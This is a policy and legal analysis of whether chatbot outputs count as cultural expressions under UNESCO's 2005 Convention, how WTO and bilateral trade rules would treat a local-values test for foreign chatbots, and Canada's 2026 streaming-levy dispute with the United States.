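Creators' organizations want a stricter text. The *Proposed Revision of the Operational Guidelines for the Implementation of the Convention*, from the International Federation of Coalitions for Cultural Diversity (IFCCD), which represents many of them, asks states to reserve public support for works that come from a human creative process. It warns that the clause on AI-assisted works could open copyright and subsidies to largely AI-generated products. IFCCD's president, Prieur (2026), in *Proposed revisions to the Operational Guidelines*,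 called a right to use AI "an absolute contradiction" in a text meant to protect artists. *Joint Advocacy for Operational Guidelines under the 2005 Convention* (2026), which CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, also supports, adds that the guidelines should protect human creativity rather than encourage AI adoption. The International Authors Forum, whose member organizations represent over 700,000 creators, was warmer about the draft as a whole and welcomed the amendments as timely (IAF, 2026). IFCCD (2026) reported that the treaty's intergovernmental committee allowed more time for review in February 2026.

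Some of the creators' legal arguments are weak. Marie-Julie Desrochers, the federation's secretary general, argued that technological neutrality bars the treaty's instruments from promoting any particular technology. Yet the 2017 guidelines reaffirm neutrality and also list encouraging "the use of digital tools" among their aims. The IFCCD also wants synthetic content excluded but does not want UNESCO to define how much human involvement is enough, which leaves the hard cases to copyright law. Courts and agencies have only begun to deal with such cases. Letrône describes a Beijing court that granted a user copyright in an AI-generated work because the user had put enough into producing it, while the US Copyright Office looks for sufficient expressive elements from the user.

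The creators also have an interest in the outcome. The IFCCD cites a UNESCO report in which 79 percent of creators see AI as a threat to their livelihoods. The IFCCD's amendments are mostly about consent, pay and jobs, and have little to do with what a chatbot tells people about their parents. But the creators are probably right on the basic point, because Article 4 supports them.

Their reading also takes less away from a state worried about foreign AI than it might seem. The state can still protect human expressions against AI answers even if those answers are not cultural expressions. If they are, a foreign model's answers gain some standing, because under Article 2 states that support local expressions should also promote openness to other cultures. If a government established that an American chatbot's advice is "cultural", the developer could cite Article 2 against that government.

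### Four test cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Yoruba story about a tortoise. The story will have cultural content because it has symbolic meaning and an artistic dimension and draws on the identity of a people. Whether it is a cultural expression depends on where it came from. If the chatbot retells a traditional tale, the tale is an expression that Yoruba society created, and the chatbot conveys it. The 2017 guidelines list "a computer program" as one means of transmitting expressions. If a novelist writes the story and uses the chatbot to try out endings, the treaty covers the story because of the novelist's creativity. But if the user types one line and the model generates the rest, the story fails the creativity requirement.

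Stories invented by a model would have no protection as cultural expressions, although a state could still act against them if they were crowding out the work of real storytellers. This is awkward because a model is most likely to get a culture wrong when it invents stories, as with the Indian stories in which annotators found many misrepresentations.

When a chatbot advises someone on whether to move in with aging parents, its answer may well contain cultural values, but it is difficult to say whose identity they express. The countries whose survey answers are closest to the models' include the Netherlands and Japan, which have different cultures. The creativity requirement is a further obstacle, and it would be one even if a person gave the advice. A newspaper columnist's essay on the same dilemma could be a cultural expression because it is a piece of creative writing. But the chatbot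 is doing the work of a social worker advising a family, which is a professional service that nobody would call a cultural one.

Article 4 doesn't cover everyday advice, which is the most important case because it is where an AI system's default values take effect. Since the treaty doesn't define culture, a state could instead argue that a rule about such advice is a measure focused on "culture as such". But this argument is not strong, because Article 3 limits the treaty to measures related to the diversity of cultural expressions, and a rule about family advice would affect those only indirectly, if at all.

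*It summarizes a territorial dispute.* Japan and China both claim a group of islands that the Japanese call the Senkaku and the Chinese call the Diaoyu, so a model takes a position, or seems to, when it picks a name. The dispute has symbolic meaning for both nations, and a historian's book about it could be a cultural expression. A short factual summary is closer to information, and one generated by a model also has no human creator.

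The treaty would also be of little use to a government that wanted to dictate the answer. Article 2 prohibits invoking the Convention to infringe human rights, and it lists freedom of expression and information among those rights. Letrône notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek declines any request that mentions Taiwan's political situation. The treaty would not support a state that required every chatbot on its territory to do the same, even if the state called this cultural protection.

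Accounting code written by an AI system is the easy case, because it has no cultural content. Writing code can be creative, and Xanthaki counts engineering and everyday problem-solving among the fields of human creativity. But a script that adds up sales tax may follow Danish tax law without being an expression of Danish identity. A video game is also code, but it can qualify as cultural expression because of its story and images.

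A single chatbot subscription can cover all four uses. The clause about a "specific attribute, use or purpose" lets a lawyer classify each use separately, but a government that wants to regulate or tax the company has to decide how to treat the service as a whole.

### Where the comparison with media breaks down

A state could accept all this and still borrow the methods of media law without relying on the treaty. It would then face several differences between a chatbot and a film or broadcast.

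A regulator can go through a broadcaster's schedule or a streaming service's catalog and work out what share of it is European. A model has nothing comparable, because it generates each answer when a user asks, and its answer to the same question may be different an hour later. Regulators could instead put a fixed set of questions to a model in many wordings, as researchers do, and publish the average with a margin of error. Culture also does not have to come in finished works, since under UNESCO's 2017 guidelines states should support art that is interactive and takes place in real time.

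Sampling an AI system's answers works better for measurement than for determining compliance. Unlike a broadcaster, which can count its programs to know whether it has met a quota, a developer cannot check its system's answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The system's score can also change with the format of the questions.

Another difference is that people watch a film for its own sake, whereas they ask for advice because they have a decision to make. Cultural law may therefore be the wrong model for AI systems that give advice. Societies usually govern advice through rules on professional competence, honesty and liability, and they don't require a financial adviser to reflect the national culture.

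Supporters of protection think the opposite, that influence through advice strengthens their case. A chatbot may tell a daughter whether to leave home, which is more direct than showing her a film about someone who does. Letrône argues that as generative AI plays a larger part in spreading information, it gains more power to change how people form their identities. Crismani (2025), in *The Risks of "Cultural Invisibility" in the Age of AI*, likewise sees AI influencing social practices, language and thought as well as the arts. Supporters therefore reason that if states may protect culture against films, they have even more reason to protect it against a system that advises people on their choices.

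Both articles assert this influence without measuring it, though the experiments in which people adopted an AI system's wording and opinions make it plausible. The argument does show that more is at stake than with film. But the stakes are also higher for government control, since a ministry that set a chatbot's answer about aging parents would be taking part in the family's decision too. Greater influence also doesn't make advice a cultural expression under Article 4, which has no test of influence and covers even a novel that nobody reads.

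Personalization also weakens the comparison. Everyone who watches a film sees the same film, but a model can give a Danish user and a Nigerian user different answers. If it can adapt to each of them, a national rule may be unnecessary, and it may also be hard to say what the rule would apply to. This is less of a difference from streaming services, whose recommendation systems already show each customer a different selection. The 2017 guidelines call on states to make such systems more transparent, so that they offer users a wide range of expressions. Users who never ask a model for a particular outlook would still get the default, and experiments are needed to find out how well such requests work.

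Personalization also raises a problem that film quotas never had, because somebody has to decide what a user's culture is before an answer can be adapted to it. A woman in Berlin with Turkish parents might want the advice her grandmother would give, or what her German colleagues would say, or neither. A quota for German films leaves her free to watch something else, but a chatbot that guesses her culture from her name has made part of the choice for her. Under Article 2, protecting diversity depends on individuals being able to choose cultural expressions.

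Finally, media law works by supporting producers. A quota for Danish films gives work to Danish directors and actors, who decide what to put on the screen. A value default has no such group to support. If a regulator required a chatbot to lean toward Danish views of family life, no Danish author would gain an audience, and somebody would first have to write down what the Danish view is. Supporters of such a rule can reply that public money could pay Danish writers and archives to supply training text. That would be much closer to traditional cultural policy, but the developer would still decide how much that text affects the chatbot's answers.

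## The cultural exception in trade law and where AI services fall

A government that makes rules for foreign chatbots has to consider trade law, regardless of what UNESCO's convention covers. The texts of the World Trade Organization contain no cultural exception, as Burri notes, though politicians often talk as if trade law had one. Governments rely instead on an old article about cinema, on having declined to commit to opening certain sectors, on listed exemptions that let them favor some countries over others, and on clauses in bilateral agreements.

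GATT bans import quotas on all goods and requires national treatment for them, meaning that foreign products must be treated no worse than domestic ones. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, is looser. Each state has a schedule listing the service sectors it has agreed to open. For each sector, it can promise market access, national treatment or both, with or without conditions. In sectors it has not listed, it may favor domestic suppliers over foreign ones as much as it wants.

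The GATS duty of most-favored-nation (MFN) treatment applies even to sectors a state has not listed. A state must treat the suppliers of every WTO member as well as it treats those of any other country. It could avoid this duty only by listing exemptions.

### Screen quotas for cinema

Article IV of GATT covers cinema, and the WTO's *Article IV Special Provisions relating to Cinematograph Films* gives its conditions. A state that limits foreign films by quantity must do so through a screen quota, which reserves a share of each cinema's screen time over a year or more for national films. The state may not divide the remaining time among foreign countries. States that already reserved time for films from a particular foreign country could continue, but not above the level of April 10, 1947. Screen quotas are also open to negotiation. West Germany promised to keep any quota to 27 percent, then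 withdrew the promise in 1956.

Governments never agreed whether Article IV covers television. In the early 1960s the United States argued that limits on foreign programs technically broke the national treatment rule, but that some of the article's principles might apply to them. A working party could not settle the question. When the United States complained about European television rules in 1991, the European Economic Community answered that broadcasting was a service and so essentially outside GATT. Article IV is very unlikely to cover chatbots, since it doesn't clearly cover even television and chatbots have no screen time to reserve.

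### The 1993 compromise

A dispute over services nearly caused the Uruguay Round to fail. The European Community and Canada wanted to keep everything related to culture out of the new agreements, but in practice the dispute was about audiovisual services, meaning film, broadcasting and recorded sound. The Europeans proposed an annex that would have largely exempted these services from the rules on most-favoured-nation treatment, national treatment and market access. According to Burri, they argued that markets for cultural goods fail without state intervention and that Europe's identity depended on its audiovisual industry. They also wanted to keep their 1989 rule that most television time should go to European works. France pushed hardest, while Germany and Britain were reluctant.

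The United States, under heavy lobbying from its entertainment industry, opposed any exception, even one limited to audiovisual services. Its negotiators called such an exception disguised protectionism and took care to describe the dispute as about trade, not culture.

The Europeans did not get their annex, so GATS applies to films and broadcasts as it does to banking. But the Americans did not get the EU to include any audiovisual commitments in its schedule, and Canada made none either. The WTO's *Audiovisual Services* (2010) counts only 30 members that had made any. Twelve of them had done so while negotiating to join the organization, when applicants have little bargaining power. These 30 members attached few conditions to their commitments, apparently because they left out any service they were already restricting.

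Members were much keener on exemptions from MFN treatment. The WTO counted 114 of these for audiovisual services, more than for any other sector, listed by 48 members. Such an exemption allows a state to favor some foreign producers over others, but does not protect local producers from foreign ones. EMR's *MFN exemptions in the audiovisual sector* (2018) reproduces the entries. One EU entry lets broadcasters count works from other European countries toward quotas, and another gives national treatment to films made jointly with partner countries, including Algeria and Venezuela. Spain may let European children's films be dubbed without the license it requires for other foreign films. Canada's two entries, also mainly for joint productions, give "greater diversity among foreign audiovisual works" as one of their aims. Egypt's entry covers mostly Arab countries and aims to maintain "the Arab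 culture and identity".

Nearly all these exemptions run indefinitely, although in theory they were temporary. They are of little use for AI because they cover audiovisual works and related businesses. A state that wanted to excuse friendly countries' chatbots from its rules would need a new exemption, which GATS now allows only through a waiver from the other members.

### Clauses in bilateral agreements

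Some states also wrote cultural exemptions into bilateral trade agreements. Canada obtained one in its 1988 free trade agreement with the United States, and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) later included it. The clause excluded cultural industries from the agreement but allowed the other party to respond with measures of "equivalent commercial effect". Canada could therefore protect its magazines, but the United States could respond by restricting Canadian exports to the same value. The agreement that replaced NAFTA contains a similar clause.

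Bilateral agreements can also open a market. Roy (2009), in *Beyond the main screen*, found that audiovisual services were among the sectors where such agreements went furthest beyond what states had promised under GATS.

### Canada's magazines, 1997

The first of two important WTO disputes concerned "split-run" magazines. An American publisher filled a Canadian edition with articles it had already paid for at home, then sold the edition's advertising space to companies that wanted Canadian customers. Canada banned imports of such editions and taxed them at 80 percent of the value of the advertisements in each issue.

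Canada argued that the tax applied to advertising services, for which it had made no GATS promises. In *Canada* (1997), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, rejected this argument. It reasoned that a magazine is a physical good that combines articles and advertising, and that the publisher owed the tax on each issue. It added that GATT and GATS duties can apply together, so Canada could not avoid the rules for goods just because a service was also involved.

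Canada argued on cultural grounds that magazines about Canadian people and events serve a different purpose from foreign ones, so the two do not really compete. But foreign titles made up 81.4 percent of newsstand circulation, and a Canadian task force had itself called American magazines "a close substitute". The judges decided that the newsmagazines *Time*, *Time Canada* and *Maclean's* compete directly despite the Canadian content of *Maclean's*. When Canada pointed out that market shares had hardly moved in more than 30 years, the judges replied that Canada had been protecting its magazines from competition. They also cited government statements as evidence that the tax was protective, including one that called the magazine industry vital to Canadian cultural expression.

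Canada also lost on its reduced postal rates for Canadian magazines. GATT allows subsidies paid exclusively to domestic producers, but here one public body paid another, the post office, to offer those rates. The judges held that the rule covers only payments that involve spending public revenue, and they treated reduced postage like a tax cut. A grant paid directly to the publishers would presumably have been lawful.

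Burri sees the case as a sign that WTO judges were unwilling to weigh culture against trade. That is fair, but little in the law allowed them to do so. Apart from the film article, the only cultural exception in GATT protects national treasures of artistic, historic or archaeological value, a category that does not easily fit a weekly magazine. If judges applied the same reasoning to AI, a Danish chatbot and an American one would count as competitors if Danes would use one in place of the other, however much the chatbots' values differed.

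### China's publications and music, 2009

In the second dispute, the United States challenged Chinese rules that kept foreign companies from importing books, films and recordings. State-owned importers brought in publications and checked them for forbidden content. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to open importing. It defended its rules under the GATT exception for measures "necessary" to protect public morals.

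The dispute depended on whether China's import restrictions were "necessary" to protect public morals. The judges consider how much a measure helps to protect morals and how much it restricts trade. The complaining state can then propose an alternative that restricts trade less and protects morals equally well, and the defending state has to prove that this alternative is not reasonably available. The United States proposed that the Chinese government check all the content itself. Foreign companies could then import books, which the censors could still reject.

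China objected that this would require "tremendous restructuring", with trained reviewers in many places and very fast decisions on newspapers. The WTO's Appellate Body replied that any alternative involves some change and cost, and that China had to show with evidence that the burden would be undue. The defense failed because China had not done so. It had supplied no cost figures, and its government already made the final decision on films, audiovisual products and electronic publications, owned the importers that checked the rest, and could charge fees for the work.

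The Office of the US Trade Representative called the ruling a victory for America's creative industries. The ruling did little for Chinese readers, since the American alternative left censorship in place. The law professor Qin judged that China would have to restructure its censorship system to comply, and that it did not seem prepared to do so.

The other half of the case is more important for AI. China had promised to open "sound recording distribution services" to joint ventures with foreign partners, but it barred them from distributing music over the internet. It said that it had meant compact discs, and that online music services hardly existed when it joined the WTO. The WTO judges ruled that the promise also covered downloads, because its words were "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". They reasoned that otherwise two states with identical wording in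 their schedules could have different duties depending on when each had signed.

An earlier panel had reached a similar result when Antigua complained about American limits on internet gambling. It held that a promise to allow a service across borders covers every means of delivery, including the internet. In *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, Peng notes that Taiwan's 2002 promise to open "cellular mobile phone services" now covers 5G, although its negotiators had second-generation networks in mind. But Peng also asks how to tell a new way of delivering an old service from a new service. Old promises cover the first, while states would have to negotiate over the second, and a chatbot could plausibly be either.

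### A local-values test for chatbots

Suppose a state requires foreign chatbots, but not domestic ones, to pass a test of local values. Its regulator asks each system a hundred questions in many wordings, averages the answers and compares them with a national survey. If the average is too far from the survey results, the developer may not sell subscriptions in the country. The developer's home government then brings a complaint at the WTO.

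The judges would first ask what kind of service a chatbot is. Most schedules follow a list the GATT secretariat drew up in 1991, together with a United Nations product classification. Peng notes that this system still has entries for fax services, and that scholars disagree about where Google's search engine belongs. When the United States moved against TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China claimed that US commitments on five kinds of service covered the two apps.

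Telecommunications is the easiest heading to rule out. The European Communities' *Classification in the Telecom Sector under the WTO-GATS Framework* (2005) sought to clarify this heading by defining the sector as the transmission of signals. The WTO secretariat likewise says that a promise on telecommunications does not cover content, legal advice or anything else sent over the network. The promise protects the company that carries the chatbot's answer to the user's phone, and the values test does not concern that company.

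A state that wants to regulate the chatbot freely would say that it is an audiovisual service. That category includes film production, radio, television, sound recording and an undefined "other". A system that generates videos or songs might fit, but written advice about an aging father is a poor fit because it is only text. Burri reports that the EU has nevertheless tried to have all digital media treated as audiovisual, because it has made no commitments in that category.

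The developer would say that it sells a computer service. It can point to WTO discussions, reproduced by the UN Statistics Division, in which one general view was that existing categories cover many computer services described as new. A chatbot takes in data, processes it and returns a result, much as a data processing service does. Computer services therefore looks like the best category for a general-purpose system, but this isn't certain, because in 2007 a group of WTO members circulated an understanding that separates computer services from other services that computers make possible. On that view, a chatbot that drafts contracts may be supplying legal services, and one that advises families may be supplying social services.

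How AI services are classified matters because states made very different promises under each heading. According to a 1999 presentation from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, at least 70 percent of industrialized countries had promised barrier-free access for computer services from abroad. The figure is old, but states rarely withdraw such promises.

| If judges classify the chatbot as | Usual promises | Effect on a test for foreign chatbots only |
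| --- | --- | --- |
| Audiovisual service | None from the EU, Canada and most others | The test stands, provided it treats all foreign countries alike |
| Telecommunications service | Often some, but only for carrying signals | The promises do not help the developer |
| Computer service | Often full | The test breaks national treatment, so the state needs an exception |
| The service it stands in for, such as legal advice | Varies by profession and country | The result may differ from one use to the next |

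Suppose the judges classify the chatbot as a computer service and the state has made full commitments. Market access is the less serious problem. The GATS rule lists specific kinds of limits, mostly numerical, such as a cap on the number of suppliers. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body treated a total ban on online betting as a quota of zero, and a developer whose chatbot failed the test could argue that its exclusion is one too. But the test sets no number, and any developer can pass it by changing its system. It is closer to a licensing exam, for which GATS has separate, less strict rules.

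National treatment is harder to avoid, because the state has exempted its own companies. It could fix this by testing every chatbot, foreign or domestic. A rule that applies equally to all suppliers can still break national treatment if it tilts competition toward domestic ones, but research on value defaults suggests that this rule might not. Chinese models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people, so a domestic developer could easily fail its own country's test. That would help the state's case at the WTO, but the state would then face a difficult decision about whether to enforce the test against its own developer.

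If the test does break a GATS commitment, the state can turn to the agreement's exception for measures necessary to protect public morals. The panel in the gambling case described public morals as standards of right and wrong conduct that a community maintains, and accepted that they differ from one society to another. In many countries, whether children should take in their parents is plainly a question of right and wrong, while a preference for modest phrasing in emails is probably just a matter of style. A test that covered both would be harder to defend than one limited to serious moral questions.

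The state would then have to show that the test does some good. That would be difficult on current evidence, since the writing experiments did not show AI displacing anyone's values. Values are also hard to measure, because a model's answers change with the format of the questions. The other side would surely ask whether the chatbot failed because of its values or because of the order of the answer options.

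The complaining government would also propose alternatives that restrict trade less than a ban. For example, the regulator could publish each chatbot's results and let people choose, or require developers to offer a local setting that users can turn on. Whether either would be good enough depends on the state's goal, because WTO law lets a state choose how much protection it wants. This makes it easier for a state with a more controlling aim to show that a harsh measure is necessary. A published score is enough if the state wants citizens to know a chatbot's leanings, but if it wants nobody to receive foreign defaults, only something close to the ban will do.

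Finally, the state must not apply the measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily. In the gambling case, the United States persuaded the judges that its laws were necessary to protect morals, but it failed this last condition because it could not show that the laws applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. A values test for foreign chatbots alone would almost certainly fail for the same reason, but a test for all chatbots, limited to serious moral questions and based on better measurement, would have a real chance of being upheld.

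Losing a dispute might also harm the state less than it once would have. The Appellate Body became unable to hear new appeals in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A losing state could then stall a case by filing an appeal that could not be heard. Pressure from a large trading partner is a more immediate worry for most governments.

### Source code, digital products and AI

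Newer agreements have chapters on digital trade that depend less on the old headings. An influential example is the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has linked Pacific countries such as Japan, Canada and Australia since 2018.

Its clause on digital products forbids members from treating a product worse because it or its developer comes from another member. Digital products include computer programs, text, video and images that are produced for sale and can be transmitted electronically. A model that customers download fits this definition well, but a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers fits less well because the customer receives an answer written on request. The clause is not limited to sectors that a state has listed, so where it applies, testing only foreign chatbots would breach it even if the state had made no commitments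 on computer services. The clause does not cover subsidies or broadcasting, and states can invoke the public morals exception.

Another CPTPP clause stops a member from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale. This wouldn't hinder a regulator that only asks a chatbot questions, but it would matter to one that wanted to find out why a system favors certain values. It is unclear, though, whether "source code" includes a model's weights, which are learned in training rather than written by programmers. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada also protects algorithms expressed in the code, but it lets regulators obtain the code and the algorithms for a specific investigation. The CPTPP allows a state to require changes to source code so that software complies with a lawful regulation. That may be the most useful provision for a state with a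 rule on AI systems' default values, provided the rule is consistent with the agreement.

The EU has kept its cultural reservation in digital trade. The digital trade rules in its 2020 agreement with Britain do not apply to audiovisual services, so whether they cover an AI service would again depend on how the service is classified.

The agreements are mostly vague about AI itself. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI that take account of principles such as transparency, fairness and "human-centred values". This commitment would not stop a member from testing chatbots for local values, but it would offer little support for doing so.

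### The free-trade criticism

Burri criticizes how states have used their freedom under GATS. They could have made partial commitments, for instance by opening recorded music while keeping film subsidies, but most took an all-or-nothing approach and made none, even for services such as sound recording that governments seldom restrict. Roy, whom Burri quotes, complains that a state without commitments can introduce new barriers at any time, which gives foreign companies no certainty in a sector that makes heavy use of technology and creativity. Burri adds that the dispute has spread to telecommunications and electronic commerce, where it holds up rules that have little to do with culture.

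Defenders answer that cultural markets do not correct themselves once producers with a large home market take the lead. A government that has promised not to discriminate then has fewer ways to respond. This argument supports some intervention but doesn't explain why a state should refuse to promise anything about services it has no wish to restrict.

The ruling on Chinese music gives defenders a better answer. China made a promise about recordings and found eight years later that it covered a kind of business China hadn't considered. Governments can't foresee the next technology, so they have good reason to be careful with general wording in trade commitments. States that opened their computer services markets in the 1990s were thinking of payroll processing and software installation. They may also have given up some freedom to regulate AI systems that advise their citizens on family and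 religion, which nobody had any reason to debate at the time.

The critics are still right that silence is a crude form of caution. A state could promise open markets for the computer services it understands and explicitly reserve the right to regulate automated advice on moral questions. Foreign developers would then know what to expect. Writing such a reservation into a new agreement is much easier than adding one to an old schedule, because GATS entitles affected trading partners to compensation when a state withdraws a commitment.

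## Canada's cultural exemption under American trade pressure

Since 1988, Canada's trade agreements with the United States have exempted cultural industries from the ordinary rules, a kind of reservation that most countries never wrote. In 2026 Canada's regulator ordered American streaming services to pay more toward Canadian programs, and within two weeks the government was backing down. The episode tests how far a legal exemption protects a state that depends on the other party's market. Trade between the two countries came to $872.3 billion in 2025 (Percival, 2026, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*).

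### What the clause protects and what it costs

Canada's current cultural exemption is Article 32.6 of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020. Global Affairs Canada publishes the text as *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. Under paragraph 2, the agreement does not apply to Canadian measures on cultural industries, apart from a rule on customs duties and a few on television programming. Paragraph 3 gives the United States and Mexico the same exemption for their measures on Canadian goods, services and content.

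In exchange for the exemption, paragraph 4 keeps the right to an equivalent response from the 1988 agreement. This right applies to any measure that would have broken CUSMA without the exemption. If Canada charged American streaming services $300 million a year and spared its own, the United States could put duties on Canadian goods, cultural or not, that cost exporters about as much. According to testimony on openparliament.ca (2020), Canada should expect the United States to choose the sectors where retaliation would have the most impact, so a charge on Netflix could lead to duties on Canadian lumber.

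Lawyers disagree about how easily the United States could use this right. Johnson (2020), in *The CUSMA Cultural Exemption*, calls it a self-help provision that appears to bypass normal dispute settlement. Canada could still bring a case to argue that its measure never needed the exemption, or that the response was too large. Stephens, in *The Recent CRTC Decision on US Streamers and CUSMA*, thinks a trade panel would have to rule first. The wording supports Johnson's reading, because paragraph 4 applies "notwithstanding any other provision" and mentions no panel.

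Johnson, who advised the Canadian government during the NAFTA negotiations, also points out that the 1988 agreement protected Canada better than CUSMA does. Its rules on services applied only to listed services, and hardly any cultural services were listed. A measure on an unlisted service broke no rule, so it gave the United States no right to respond. CUSMA's rules apply to every service a country has not reserved, so more Canadian measures now depend on the exemption, which allows the United States to respond.

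### From the levy to the collapse of the talks

Canada had already made one concession in June 2025, when it dropped a planned tax on large digital companies days after President Trump threatened to suspend trade talks (Geist (2026), in *Culture Off the Table?*). That November, IIPA (2025), an alliance of American copyright industries, complained that Canada's Online Streaming Act made streaming services pay into funds meant for Canada's own industry. The dates of the 2026 events below come from Appleton (2026), in *They Already Had Almost Everything*, unless another source is cited.

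- May 21: The CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, set the contribution for large foreign streaming services at 15 percent of their Canadian revenue. It also published a framework for prominence rules.
- June 3: The government moved to have the 15 percent decision reversed and promised about $600 million a year of federal money instead.
- July 1: The United States declined to renew CUSMA in its current form. The agreement stays in force, but ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* notes that the members must now review it every year until 2036.
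- July 17: The Department of Justice told a court that the government also meant to end an earlier contribution of 5 percent, set in 2024.
- July 20: Trump signed proclamations imposing 50 percent duties on many Canadian goods from August 19. According to EY's *New 50% tariffs imposed on a range of Canadian goods* (2026), they cited Canadian discrimination against American alcohol, vehicles and dairy products.
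- August 18: Trump announced a deal, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer wrote that it would include "digital trade alignment", without explaining the phrase. Trump put the duties off for three days so that negotiators could finish the text.
- August 21: Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended the talks with less than an hour to go. The duties took effect just after midnight.

Appleton writes that on June 3 the government "directed" the regulator to reverse its decision, but Stephens observes in *How Did Content Discoverability Become a Third-Rail Issue for Canada-US Trade Talks?* that it had still not issued a directive after the talks collapsed. The government was still working on one in late October, when Legree (2026) reported on the plans in *Liberal MPs promise streamers will still have to fund Cancon*. By then it had only announced its retreat and confirmed it in court.

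Canada had also lost no income. Foreign streaming services never paid the 5 percent, because the courts had suspended it while the companies appealed. The 15 percent lasted 13 days before the government disowned it.

### Why the talks failed

Janice Charette, Canada's chief negotiator, told CBC that the Americans were still asking Canada to drop its prominence rules "right up until the final negotiating session", as Appleton quotes her. She said Canada was willing to discuss payments but would never give up measures that protect the French language.

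Greer denied this on the same network. According to CJME's August 26 report, he said that the United States had made no last-minute demands and that French-language content was the "farthest thing from the red line". But when CNN had asked Trump whether the Americans had changed terms in the final hours, he had replied, "That sounds like me." Greer said that Trump was speaking off the cuff.

The two accounts agree that the Americans raised the subject but differ on how hard they pressed it. Greer conceded that his side had asked about the Online Streaming Act and about Bill 109, a Quebec law on French-language content in streaming services. RTHK (2026) noted that his office had listed the French-language requirements as a trade barrier in its 2026 report. No neutral party has described the talks, and each government had a reason to blame the other.

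CJME reported that Greer also called the payments the real problem. Appleton replies that a complaint Canada settled in June cannot have broken up talks in August, but this is too quick. The regulator had received no directive, and the culture minister was still saying that streaming services would have to "reinvest" in Canadian production, so American negotiators could reasonably have wanted the concession in writing.

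Disputes over goods were probably the larger cause. In an interview carried by PBA, a speaker for the Canadian side said three or four issues were unresolved, including which vehicles would get lower tariffs and how to treat products made from steel and aluminum. Stephens gives most weight to a late American move to exclude medium and heavy trucks. The Americans also wanted some say over Canada's future trade agreements with other countries, though Charette said it was unclear whether they meant consultation, approval or a veto. Canada's ambassador said no single issue had caused the deal to fail, and Appleton agrees.

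Culture may have received extra attention because it was a popular reason to walk away. Stephens argues that the American demand let Carney's government present itself as the defender of Canadian culture, and several by-elections were only weeks off.

### What the exemption did

The clause held in one sense. When the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Trump's war on Canadian cultural policy* examined the dispute, the United States had not called the streaming law a breach of CUSMA, although it could have requested consultations at any time. The July proclamations relied on Section 338 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 rather than on the CUSMA right to an equivalent response, and they applied even to goods that qualify for lower duties under CUSMA.

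That also made the limit in paragraph 4 irrelevant. After the May ruling, Geist (2026), in *From Levy to Liability*, warned of retaliatory tariffs worth hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly what an equivalent response might have been. The actual duties applied to almost $28 billion of Canadian exports. At 50 percent, they would cost nearly $14 billion a year if trade continued unchanged. The official grounds were alcohol, vehicles and dairy, so the duties were not a response to the streaming levy. But they show that a promise of proportionate retaliation gives little protection when the stronger party can act outside the agreement.

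### Developments to December 2026

The regulator went ahead with its prominence rules within days of the collapse (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). Canada also put its own tariffs on C$27.6 billion ($20 billion) of American goods from September 8. But the government did not take back its concession on payments, though it had received nothing in return. In September Carney ruled out restoring either the payments or the digital tax (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Carney says he won't backtrack on digital services tax, streamers' CanCon payments*). In October the House of Commons voted 298 to 23 against a motion to keep the payments, with every Liberal and Conservative member opposed (The Wire Report, 2026, *MPs vote down Bloc motion asking for restoration of streaming levy*).

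It is unclear whether the payments are gone for good. Members of the governing party have promised that streaming services will still have to fund Canadian programs in some form. In mid-November, Carney's office would not say whether it had ruled out such contributions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026).

Talks with Washington have resumed. *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026) reported that Canada's negotiators argued privately in November for an early deal, to avoid the economic pain of waiting out Trump's last two years in office. *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal* (Percival, 2026) reported that the main obstacles were cars, steel, aluminum and lumber. As of December 2, Canadian officials hoped for a preliminary deal around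 the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Trump has threatened to double the tariff on Canadian cars to 50 percent on January 1.

Streaming is no longer on the list of main obstacles to a deal, but American companies are still pursuing the issue. Collins (2026) reported in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* that an industry group representing Amazon, Google and Apple has asked the White House to press for the repeal of the Online Streaming Act. Canada could still concede the prominence rules as part of a deal.

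### What other countries have conceded

Malaysia gave up more on paper. In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that it signed with the United States in October 2025, it promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. It also promised not to make American social media platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund, which rules out one kind of platform levy. It agreed to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. Consultation is the mildest of the three things Charette thought the Americans might want from Canada.

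Indonesia agreed in a July 2025 framework to exempt American companies and goods from local content requirements. "Local content" here mainly means locally made parts, so we can learn little from the agreement about films or broadcasts.

Malaysia also agreed not to discriminate against American digital services, and a chatbot would very likely count as one. So although none of these promises is about the values of AI systems, a values test that applied only to foreign chatbots would be hard to reconcile with the agreement, whether or not Malaysia had promised anything on computer services at the WTO.

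Other governments have kept or extended their levies. Australia's law on streaming investment is in force, and Germany's cabinet has approved a plan to make streaming services reinvest 8 percent of their German revenue in local production. Heiber, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, notes that American trade officials are scrutinizing both. Australia sells a much smaller share of its exports to the United States than Canada does, which may partly explain why it has kept its law.

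### Payments and visibility

According to Geist, whose account fits the record so far, the government was open to cutting mandatory payments but would not give up the power to regulate how services distribute and promote culture. He calls this openness a significant shift, since Canada's cultural sector had long treated payments as central to policy.

Several things could explain the difference. Public money can replace a levy, as the $600 million was meant to do, but it cannot put a program on Netflix's home screen. Prominence is also tied to the French language, which no federal government can easily bargain away. A less flattering explanation is that the prominence rules were easy to defend because the regulator had not yet worked out what services would have to do. If trucks and steel decided the matter, Canada has not shown that it would have refused an otherwise good deal to save those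 rules.

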